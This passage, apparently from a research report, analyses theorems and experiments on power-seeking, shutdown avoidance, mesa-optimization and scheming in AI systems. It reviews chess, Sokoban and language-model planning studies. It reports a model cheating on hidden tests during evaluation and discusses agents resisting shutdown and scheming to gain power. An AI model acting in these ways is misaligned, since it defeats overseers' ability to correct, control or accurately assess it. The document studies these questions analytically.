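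One agent can gain power without others losing any. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents are more likely to compete for power if they want different things and won't give way, but Tarsney leaves the question of when this happens to future work. Tarsney reports a more negative conclusion from Gallow, that some instrumental goals are convergent but power-seeking is not one of them. Thorstad reports Gallow's related argument that we cannot show agents will seek power in any troubling sense without making substantial assumptions about what they want.

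Even absolute convergence implies little about near-optimal agents. Suppose the robot values the three outcomes at 1, 0.95 and 0.95. The small battery is then worth 0.98 and the large one 0.99. Every maximiser takes the large battery, but a robot that takes the small one has a regret of only about 0.01. As with the warning light, the guarantee no longer holds if the agent is allowed a little regret.

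### Decision-makers that change course when their rewards change

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any process that uses a setting, such as a reward function, to choose between a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B. The process is *retargetable* n-fold from A to B if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and all the rearranged settings produced this way are distinct. It follows that, among all the rearrangements of any given setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

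Suppose training produces a robot that goes to the outcome with the highest reward half of the time, and to a random one of the eleven outcomes otherwise. Its average reward is about 0.71 when the best possible is 0.92, so it is far from optimal. If shutdown has the highest reward, the robot shuts down about 55 per cent of the time. If we swap shutdown's reward with that of any of the other ten outcomes, the robot stays on about 95 per cent of the time. Training is therefore retargetable ten-fold, and at least ten times as many reward settings favour staying on as favour shutdown.

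A robot that ignores its rewards and picks one of the eleven outcomes at random also "tends to seek power" in this sense. Whatever the setting, it ends up switched on ten times out of eleven, because ten of the outcomes require it to be on. So the result can hold for a system with no goal at all, and it covers many kinds of systems partly because its conclusion is weak. The theorem doesn't apply to a "stubborn" process that always chooses A, because that process is not retargetable.

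Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods are more retargetable. Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, could not train a player to leave the first room, whatever the rewards were. Suppose a stronger algorithm can explore a few more rooms, and the player earns a fixed number of points for each item it holds at the end. If a key is worth more than a sword, the player may stay in the first room with the key. If we swap the two values, it leaves to get the sword.

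This makes sense for a general-purpose system, which must produce different results when people give it different goals. But the theorem about shutdown requires that changing the rewards can turn a system that accepts shutdown into one that avoids it. Developers might build a robot that follows its instructions about keys and swords and always obeys the off switch. Such a robot is retargetable between tasks but not away from shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli list non-retargetable systems and aligned systems among the cases that their results don't show to be dangerous.

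### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly answer the complaint that rearranged goals are irrelevant to a trained agent by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

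Suppose the agent then reaches a new state, from which it can shut down or continue but can't return to any state it visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of the unseen states doesn't change which actions were best in training, so every goal produced this way is still compatible with training. Whenever a goal favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to, and get a goal that favours continuing. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is about 91 per cent for ten states.

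The proof depends on several assumptions.

- The agent has learned a goal, and training picks that goal at random from those that fit.
- The agent acts optimally for the learned goal.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the distant future.
- The new situation is cut off from everything the agent saw in training.

The conditions on rewards and the future matter because shutdown here gives its reward only once, while the agent can collect the reward of another state repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that the agent reaches on the twentieth step and never leaves is worth about 1.35 immediate visits, so it can replace shutdown. If the agent reaches it on the thirtieth step, it is worth only about 0.47, which is too little to replace shutdown. If rewards could be negative, an agent that lost reward at every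 step might prefer to be shut down as soon as possible.

The agent still has to be optimal for its own goal, though no longer for the reward its developers chose. If it is only near-optimal, some of the 91 per cent will allow shutdown, as in the earlier table. The assumption of a random draw is also open to Thorstad's objection. A system that learned not to rob people on its training streets would probably not treat robbery on a new street as an open question. Krakovna and Kramar show that success in training does not logically rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown, and that such goals are numerous when unseen states can have any rewards. They leave the question of how likely their assumptions are to hold for future work.

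### What finishing a task requires

One simple claim of necessity applies to near-optimal agents and doesn't depend on counting goals. Suppose some policy can complete a task with certainty, and the agent has to keep running until the task is done. If an agent's regret is δ, the probability that it shuts down before finishing is at most δ.

In the proof, the best possible chance of success is 1, so an agent with regret δ succeeds with probability 1 − δ. Every early shutdown is a failure, so the probability of early shutdown is at most δ. If the best policy succeeds only with probability V*, this limit becomes 1 − V*(1 − δ). With V* = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 24 per cent.

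Long tasks make this quite demanding. If the robot has to keep a machine running for 1,000 days and has a regret of 0.05, its chance of shutting down during that time is at most 5 per cent. If the daily risk is constant, it is at most about 0.005 per cent.

But the claim concerns what happens to the agent and implies nothing about its motives. A dishwasher that completes 99 per cent of its cycles satisfies the same limit because people rarely switch it off mid-cycle. Whether a good agent must *resist* shutdown also depends on how often somebody tries to stop it and whether it could prevent this.

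Suppose engineers try to switch the robot off in 10 per cent of runs, and it could disable the switch and always finish. A robot with a regret of 0.02 can stop early in at most 2 per cent of all runs, so it must finish in at least 80 per cent of the runs in which the engineers try to stop it. If they try in only 1 per cent of runs, a robot that always obeys has a regret of at most 0.01. A robot could therefore have an excellent record without ever resisting, because obeying would rarely keep it from finishing.

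If the robot cannot bypass the switch, even the best policy fails when the engineers use the switch, so obeying does not increase regret. A robot that stops when told also succeeds if its task is to repair the machine unless an engineer says stop. The pressure to resist comes from having both a task that counts every interruption as a failure and an environment in which resistance works.

The same argument applies to resources. If a repair can succeed with certainty and requires two hours of charge, a robot with regret δ must have that charge with probability at least 1 − δ. It doesn't need a second battery that wouldn't improve its chance of success. If a second battery would raise that chance from 0.97 to 0.99, going without it means a regret of about 0.02, so only robots with a lower regret than that need it.

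Once the repair is done, the robot can shut down and give up its tools without affecting its success. Open-ended power-seeking would require a different goal, such as keeping as many machines as possible working for as long as possible, where extra time and resources might always help. A robot can be good at a wide range of tasks without such a goal. It could do thousands of different repairs almost perfectly, take only the parts it needs for each, and switch itself off after every one.

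## Mesa-optimization: must capable systems contain their own search and their own goal?

Developers can train a robot to do good repairs without writing a goal into it. Training adjusts the robot's network until its repairs score well, and many different computations could produce the same scores. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) examines when training would produce a network that searches for good options itself and judges them by a goal of its own. If every capable system must work this way, each will have a goal that its developers didn't write and may not have wanted.

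### What counts as an optimizer

On their definition, a system is an *optimizer* if it searches internally among possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is itself an optimizer, because it searches among possible networks for one that scores well on the developers' measure. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and its measure the *base objective*. If the network that training finds is also an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective inside it is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

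This definition uses the mechanical sense of "contains". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. An observer could still invent an objective for the cap, as Shah did for the twitching robot. So a coherence theorem, which concerns only behaviour, cannot show that a system is a mesa-optimizer.

### Why training might produce one

The first reason is that search copes well with variety. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimisation, measured in bits, each of which halves the range of remaining options. Training can do this work in advance by building fixed rules into the network, or the network can do it by searching as it runs. Noughts and crosses has simple rules for perfect play, so a network can learn them and doesn't need to search. In a varied environment, search has an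 advantage because it can concentrate on the current situation, while training has to spread its effort over every situation that might arise.

They illustrate this with a small model. There are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimisation in total. Building a search that supplies x bits in any situation costs f(x), and training divides the rest equally among the situations. Each situation therefore gets

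(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. The paper leaves f open, so suppose that P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x².

| Situations (N) | Search that training favours (x) | Total bits per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The table shows when search is *better*, which is a claim about what training will tend to produce. The same model supports a claim of necessity if we fix the level of performance. Suppose 8 bits per situation is good enough. Habits alone can supply that for up to 125 situations. With 200 situations, every system that reaches this level must do at least 3.7 bits of its own search, and with 1,000 situations, at least 7.6 bits. If 4 bits per situation is good enough, habits alone are sufficient for up to 250 situations.

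The model's conclusion depends largely on the assumption that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. But a repair robot that has learned to check the fuse first can use that habit on hundreds of different machines. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

The second reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a procedure for finding answers can be shorter than a list of them. A list of turns for a route through 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, and a program that can solve any maze may well be shorter. Training that strongly favours short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

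A preference for speed has the opposite effect, because searching takes longer than using a prepared answer. Hubinger and colleagues offer the "speculative conjecture" that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

Training must also be able to produce a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network through many small changes, and a partly built search procedure may be useless. Search should develop more easily in networks that can store intermediate results and return to them.

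### Possibilities, tendencies and necessities

The paper makes several kinds of claim, and few of them are claims of necessity.

| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| A neural network could run a planning algorithm | Possibility |
| Varied tasks, a bias towards simplicity and access to memory favour mesa-optimizers | Tendency |
| Each level of performance takes a minimum amount of optimisation, either in training or afterwards | Necessity, but not of *internal* search |
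| Tasks such as chess are "arguably" solvable only by search at the time of use | Necessity, given limits on computing power |
| A model that learns each answer separately is never a mesa-optimizer | Impossibility |

Some later accounts are more confident. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites three pressures that "render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems", although the 2019 paper also describes pressures against it and calls the conditions that produce it very poorly understood. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) is closer to the 2019 paper, saying that internal optimisation "can be advantageous" and can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model.

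The claim about chess comes closest to what an argument for AI risk needs. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that if a simple learning algorithm with no built-in planning could train a network to play chess well, the network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A tree search considers possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on.

### Search, an objective and the wrong objective

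The argument from mesa-optimization combines three features: the system searches, it has an objective of its own, and that objective differs from the one its developers trained it on. A system can have some of these features without the others.

A navigation program searches thoroughly for the fastest route, but it has no lasting destination of its own because a user supplies a new one each time. A thermostat stores a target temperature but doesn't search, since it never compares possible plans.

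Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try out many options, compare them and keep the best. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, gets only one attempt and keeps correcting its course. A controller may contain a search, but it can be very effective without one if its designer has already worked out good responses. The definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) fits selection, so evidence that a system reliably steers towards a result is not enough to show that it meets the definition.

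A mesa-optimizer's objective may or may not be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot scores well. In a new home, it might vacuum up the soil from a potted plant. They call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The example shows that a system can score well in training with a wrong objective, but not that a capable system must have one.

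The base objective scores whole networks, while a mesa-objective scores the options one network is considering. To say that the two objectives agree, we therefore have to specify a range of situations and check whether choosing by the mesa-objective gives good results on the base objective in all of them.

A system can also fail badly without any internal search. Matthew Barnett argued this in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), using the example of a program that lands a simulated spacecraft by following if-then rules. In a more capable version, the rules could call on powerful subroutines. Suppose a maintenance robot learns the rule "dismantle any machine with a red tag" in buildings where red tags mark scrap. In a hospital that puts red tags on its emergency generators, it will skilfully dismantle them. The robot does this without comparing outcomes or consulting an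 objective, so a developer who searched it for a mesa-optimizer would not find one.

The blogger nostalgebraist's *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022) questions the second feature. It describes a mind with a "wrapper", an outer part that holds a fixed goal and directs all the mind's other abilities toward it. Nothing the mind learns can change the goal. Such a mind may be possible and may be dangerous, but people, our best example of general intelligence, do not seem to work like this. They reflect on what they want and sometimes change it. An agent that already has a fixed goal has a reason to protect it, because it is less likely to achieve the goal if the goal changes. This is one reply to the essay, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to have a fixed goal.

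Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search is enough to expect such an objective. They call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### The argument from general-purpose search

*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) makes the best-known case for expecting capable systems to contain search. Wentworth is referring to the process he described for the agent structure problem, which can turn many different goals into plans. For example, someone planning a trip abroad starts with the hardest part, perhaps the flight, and then treats getting to the airport as a smaller problem of the same kind.

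His argument has roughly four steps.

1. In a varied world, almost any task breaks down into sub-goals that differ from case to case. A repair might require a spare part, a ladder or an engineer's signature.
2. One procedure that can plan for any sub-goal is much more compact than a separate procedure for each.
3. The shortcuts that make such a search fast depend mostly on the environment, not the goal. If the robot knows that the lift is slow at noon, this helps it reach any room on another floor. The search can also generate shortcuts by ignoring some of the constraints, as when straight-line distance serves as a rough guide to a route.
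4. Training favours compact solutions, so it will tend to find the general procedure.

Search should help on tasks that nobody listed in advance, because it lets a system find answers that it could not have stored.

Because of step 4, the conclusion is a tendency that depends on how strongly training favours compactness over speed. A system can also solve a problem with neither a stored answer nor search, because a habit learned on old problems often works on new ones. A good driver, for example, can handle an unfamiliar junction without comparing plans.

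The argument also provides less support for a system having its own goal than for it having its own search. A general-purpose search is valuable because it accepts any goal, so it has no goal of its own. Something else in the system has to supply the sub-goals, and that might be a fixed objective, a user's request or a set of habits.

### Chess networks

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without explicit search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. In play, the program rates every legal move and picks the best, without looking ahead.

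The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised them. A tournament between programs showed what it still lacked. (In these ratings, a player who is 400 points ahead should win about ten points for every one that the opponent wins.)

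| Program | Explicit search | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 |

These results refute the claim that strong chess requires an explicit search at the time of play. The network might still have learned to search internally, so the prediction of Hubinger and colleagues could still be right. Depth seems to matter, as it would if the layers carried out successive steps of a search. With the same number of parameters, small networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80 per cent of puzzles, compared with 55 per cent for 2 layers and 41 per cent for 4. But deeper networks are better at many things, so this is only weak evidence of internal search.

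The program also shows how loose the 2019 definition is. It compares about 30 options and picks the one with the highest score, which is a very short search using an explicit measure. Ruoss and colleagues do not count this as search because the program never works through a sequence of moves.

The same year, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported evidence from inside a network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a study of Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, but they used only the network that proposes moves. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, since those were the most likely to require looking ahead.

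The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this in one of the middle layers, for the square where the player's move after the current one would land, cut the odds of the right current move enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Most other squares had far smaller effects. They also trained a probe that could identify that later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

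They call this an existence proof and do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In this report's terms, it establishes a possibility. Looking ahead along one promising line is also less than search, which requires comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer to showing search, with evidence that the network considers several lines of play and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does this varies greatly between positions.

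Finding a search inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. Using the earlier study's filters, they found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was working normally in the forgotten puzzles, but later layers shifted the output towards safer moves, often away from a sacrifice that would have won. When the researchers steered the network's activity away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

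So the network contains look-ahead, a preference for safe play and other habits, which together determine its move. A developer who found the look-ahead and assumed that it alone determined the output would often predict the wrong move.

Both chess networks also learned from the results of a search. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to copy Stockfish's estimates, which *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Leela's network learned to match how often a tree search had visited each move. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a network would develop look-ahead if its training involved no search.

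### Sokoban agents

The puzzle game Sokoban provides that test. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned the game through trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a planner to copy.

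The study tested whether the agent forms plans, whether it evaluates them, and whether they affect its actions. For each square, probes could predict from the agent's memory which way it would later move or push a box. Together, these predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one.

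To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then altered its memory to represent that it would never step on certain squares of the short route and would set off along the long one. This made the agent take the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer altered, compared with about 30 per cent for random alterations of the same size. Attempts to redirect a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random alterations.

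The agent's plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, a pause that would not help an agent with only a fixed list of reactions. During training, the agent began to solve more levels with this extra time at about the point when its plans became readable.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Parts of its memory store future moves, and the connections between them extend a plan one square at a time. These connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned world model. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

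This is the best evidence so far that training can produce a planner, in the mechanical sense, that nobody designed. But it shows only that this is possible, and the network had advantages. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it performs three rounds of computation before every move. Hubinger and colleagues had said that this sort of memory would favour mesa-optimizers. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent with a different architecture and in a second game, but say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

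It is less clear that these agents have an objective in the sense of the 2019 definition. The targets are visible on the board, so a plan can start from them without a stored description of the goal. The network must somehow treat targets as places for boxes, but the process that extends plans could do this without a separate score for comparing plans.

### Language models

Researchers have recently looked for planning inside language models, which produce text one word or part of a word at a time. The standard example is a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It represented "rabbit" before it began that line, and when the researchers changed the representation, the model wrote a line leading up to a different word.

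*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word, and must also shape the preceding words so that the later word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses two similar criteria. The second condition matters because a probe can often predict a later word when no planning is involved, such as when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

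In one test, models from the Qwen-3 family completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" before it gets to "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Turning off its representation of the planned word made it worse at this, and strengthening the same kind of representation in models that had failed made them better.

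The planning was much weaker in rhyming couplets. Changing the representation of the rhyme made the largest model switch to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks and no single planner.

Other models can work differently even when probes give similar results. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models on couplets. In the largest models of every family, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. It had almost no effect in every other model, including one with 70 billion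 parameters, because those models kept using the last word of the first line throughout. So advance planning at the line break is not necessary for writing couplets.

None of these experiments found a model comparing alternative plans against an objective. They concern preparation for a single word, usually a few words ahead, which is much simpler than the search in the 2019 definition. They also don't show that larger models lack such a search. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a "substantial gap" between explaining a behaviour in the small model GPT-2 and explaining planning in frontier-scale systems. When a model searches in its written reasoning instead, the objective often comes from the user's request.

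Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning takes a lot of a network's resources, so networks learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve. Training on existing text also reduces the pressure to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still sees the correct "an" before predicting "accountant". A model that learns by reinforcement on its own outputs must continue from whatever it wrote earlier, so it may gain more from planning.

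### How much search a task requires

Trained networks can work with or without internal search, so it is more useful to ask how much search a given level of performance requires. Anyone who argues that search is necessary, while allowing for imperfect systems, has to specify how much the system can store, how long it has for each decision, how much training data it has had, and how often it must succeed on unseen tasks.

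Suppose the maintenance robot works in a building with 40 rooms. Twenty of the doors may be locked on any given day, and the robot gets a list of the locked ones each morning. Some route between any two rooms is always open. For any starting room and destination, the robot has to pick which room to enter next.

A robot that searches can work outwards from its current room until it reaches the destination, examining at most 40 rooms per decision. A robot that stores every answer needs an entry for every combination of locked doors, starting room and destination. There are 2²⁰ patterns of locked doors and 40 × 39 pairs of rooms, which makes about 1.64 billion entries.

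The storing robot can save space by leaving out unusual patterns and failing on the days they occur. If each door is locked independently of the others, the space saved depends on how often the doors are locked.

| Success required | Entries if each door is locked on 1% of days | Entries if each door is locked on 50% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26,520 | 1.55 billion |
| 99% | 162,240 | 1.62 billion |
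| 100% | 1.64 billion | 1.64 billion |

If locked doors are rare, 17 patterns cover 95 per cent of days, and the entries fit in about 20 kilobytes. Perfect performance would take more than 60,000 times as many entries. If each door is as likely to be locked as open, every pattern is equally likely, and allowing a few failures saves almost no memory. In that case, a robot with one megabyte of memory cannot reach 95 per cent by storing answers in this way. Training data sets a similar limit, because a robot that learns only by memorising needs to see each entry at least once.

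This rules out a plain table, but it doesn't prove that the robot searches. The robot could store one ordinary route for each pair of rooms, along with a rule for getting round a locked door. It might then succeed on most days with a few thousand entries and without comparing routes. A proof that search is necessary would have to show that every such rule fails too often within the limits, and the number of possible rules is enormous.

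General limits from complexity theory do not fill this gap. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is *PSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no fast method can tell for every level, however large, whether it has a solution. (A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the level's size.) But that limit applies equally to searches and habits. It also concerns the worst cases among levels of unlimited size, while the agent played on 8-by-8 boards and did not have to solve every level.

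The amount of computation done in advance is easier to see in chess. Stockfish ran for the equivalent of 8,864 days to produce the estimates that trained Ruoss and colleagues' network. At 1.5 seconds per position, roughly the time Stockfish needed to rate all the moves in one position, that is enough to choose one player's moves in nearly 13 million games of 40 moves. The network plays well without looking ahead, but it is rated 412 points below Stockfish and would be expected to score only about 8.5 per cent of the points in a match between them.

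Leela's value network reaches an Elo rating of 2418 with no explicit search, and Leela reaches 2858 with 400 simulations per move. So a program can reach 2400 without simulations. It is unknown whether one can reach 2850 without them, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close the gap to Stockfish. Even if a network did reach 2850 without simulations, researchers would still have to look inside it to check whether it had learned to do the same search within its own layers.

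## From what success requires to what training produces

A theorem about what success requires covers only systems that succeed to the stated degree, so the last step of an audit is to check whether today's systems do. A feature that success doesn't require may still turn up in almost every trained system, but a claim that it will do so needs evidence about training.

### Whether current systems meet the premise

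The world-model theorems assume low regret over a wide family of goals. Current models are very capable, but unevenly so. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks that index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. We can rank the models from these scores but not calculate their regret.

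Tests on real work are easier to compare with the theorems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The two best models averaged 65 per cent. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on the index. None of the six models in that round met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

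The regret in these results depends on what counts as success. Fable 5.2 has a regret of 0.18 if success is measured in marks, assuming an employee's work would get full marks. If success means doing the job as well as an employee, the measured regret is 1, because no model ever did. Most of the theorems use all-or-nothing goals like this.

Long tasks raise a similar problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. If every task is achievable, the model's regret at that length is 0.5, the point at which Cifuentes's theorem about agents that act at random stops giving any guarantee.

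In METR's original 2025 study, models reached 80 per cent success only on tasks four or five times shorter than their time horizon. If we take a factor of four and assume, as METR did, that success follows a logistic curve, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. For a model with a 16-hour time horizon, this gives the following:

| Regret | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 hours |
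| 0.2 | 4 hours |
| 0.05 | 51 minutes |
| 0.01 | 10 minutes |

So a model that finishes two-day jobs half the time may achieve a regret of 0.01 only on ten-minute jobs. The last two rows are rough because they extend the curve well beyond the 80 per cent level. Also, Richens and colleagues measure a task's depth by its number of sub-goals, and the time a person needs for the task is a poor guide to that number.

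Even a very high benchmark score does not bound a model's regret. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. A more direct problem is that models can cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put code into its interim submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. A score obtained by cheating is weak evidence about the model's regret on the intended task.

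Establishing a worst-case bound also takes far more testing than estimating an average. To be 95 per cent confident that a system succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time at one goal, an evaluator needs 59 successes in a row. For a family of 1,000 goals, that means 59,000 trials without a failure.

None of this shows that current models lack world models. When a system doesn't meet a theorem's premise, we can't use the theorem to draw a conclusion about it either way. Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that didn't meet their theorem's premise, and an uneven system may still meet Lu and colleagues' narrower premise in part of its work.

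### Counting the ways to do well in training

Some features may be likely even though success doesn't require them. The best-known example is *scheming*, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the case for expecting it. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, from curing diseases to making paperclips, because it would behave well in training whatever that goal was.

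Carlsmith distinguishes two arguments that start from this observation. Under the *strict* counting argument, training in effect picks at random among the goals that earn a high reward, so it will probably pick a schemer's. Under the weaker *hazy* counting argument, scheming deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith relies mainly on the hazy version. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers used the standard methods of the time to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

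The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of such arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Turner and colleagues' count of reward functions can serve as a forecast only if we also have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. That condition is hard to meet for a trained system, because the purpose of training is to favour some networks over others.

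Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to Carlsmith in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), using a parallel argument with a false conclusion. Trained networks usually do well on new examples, even though far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. Counting functions would therefore wrongly predict that nearly every trained network overfits, meaning that it fails on new examples despite fitting its training examples. Belrose and Pope argue that nobody has justified treating all of an AI's possible goals as equally likely. They also doubt that a model has a goal separate from its behaviour, and without one there would be no goals to count.

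Some readers answered that networks avoid overfitting because engineers spent years finding ways to prevent it, and that nobody has comparable methods for preventing scheming. This is a fair reason not to be reassured by the example. But these readers concede that the outcome depends on the training method, which the count leaves out.

Evan Hubinger, lead author on the 2019 mesa-optimization paper, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's *parameters* instead of functions. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds, and many settings of them can produce the same function. If functions that work on new examples have far more settings than functions that don't, counting settings correctly predicts that networks will do well on new examples. On this view, the overfitting example refutes only arguments that count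 functions, and counting settings might still favour schemers.

### One set of solutions, two counts

A small example shows how much the choice of count matters. Suppose the maintenance robot sees three warning lights, A, B and C, and should repair the machine if light A is on and report it otherwise. Training covers four of the eight possible patterns of lights.

Nine on-off switches determine the robot's responses. If the first switch is off, the robot uses a list, and the other eight switches set its response to each pattern. If the first switch is on, the next two select one of four rules (repair if A is on, repair if B is on, repair if C is on, or always repair), and the last six do nothing.

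Suppose the right rule is the only rule that fits the training patterns. The four patterns outside training allow 2⁴ = 16 sets of responses, so 16 functions fit the training data. Sixteen settings of the list also fit. Another 64 settings fit by using the right rule, because the six idle switches can be in any position.

| What we count | Number that fit training | Number also right on the other patterns | Share |
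|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| Settings of the switches | 80 | 65 | 81% |

Someone who correctly counts functions will expect the robot to fail on new patterns, while someone who correctly counts settings will expect it to succeed.

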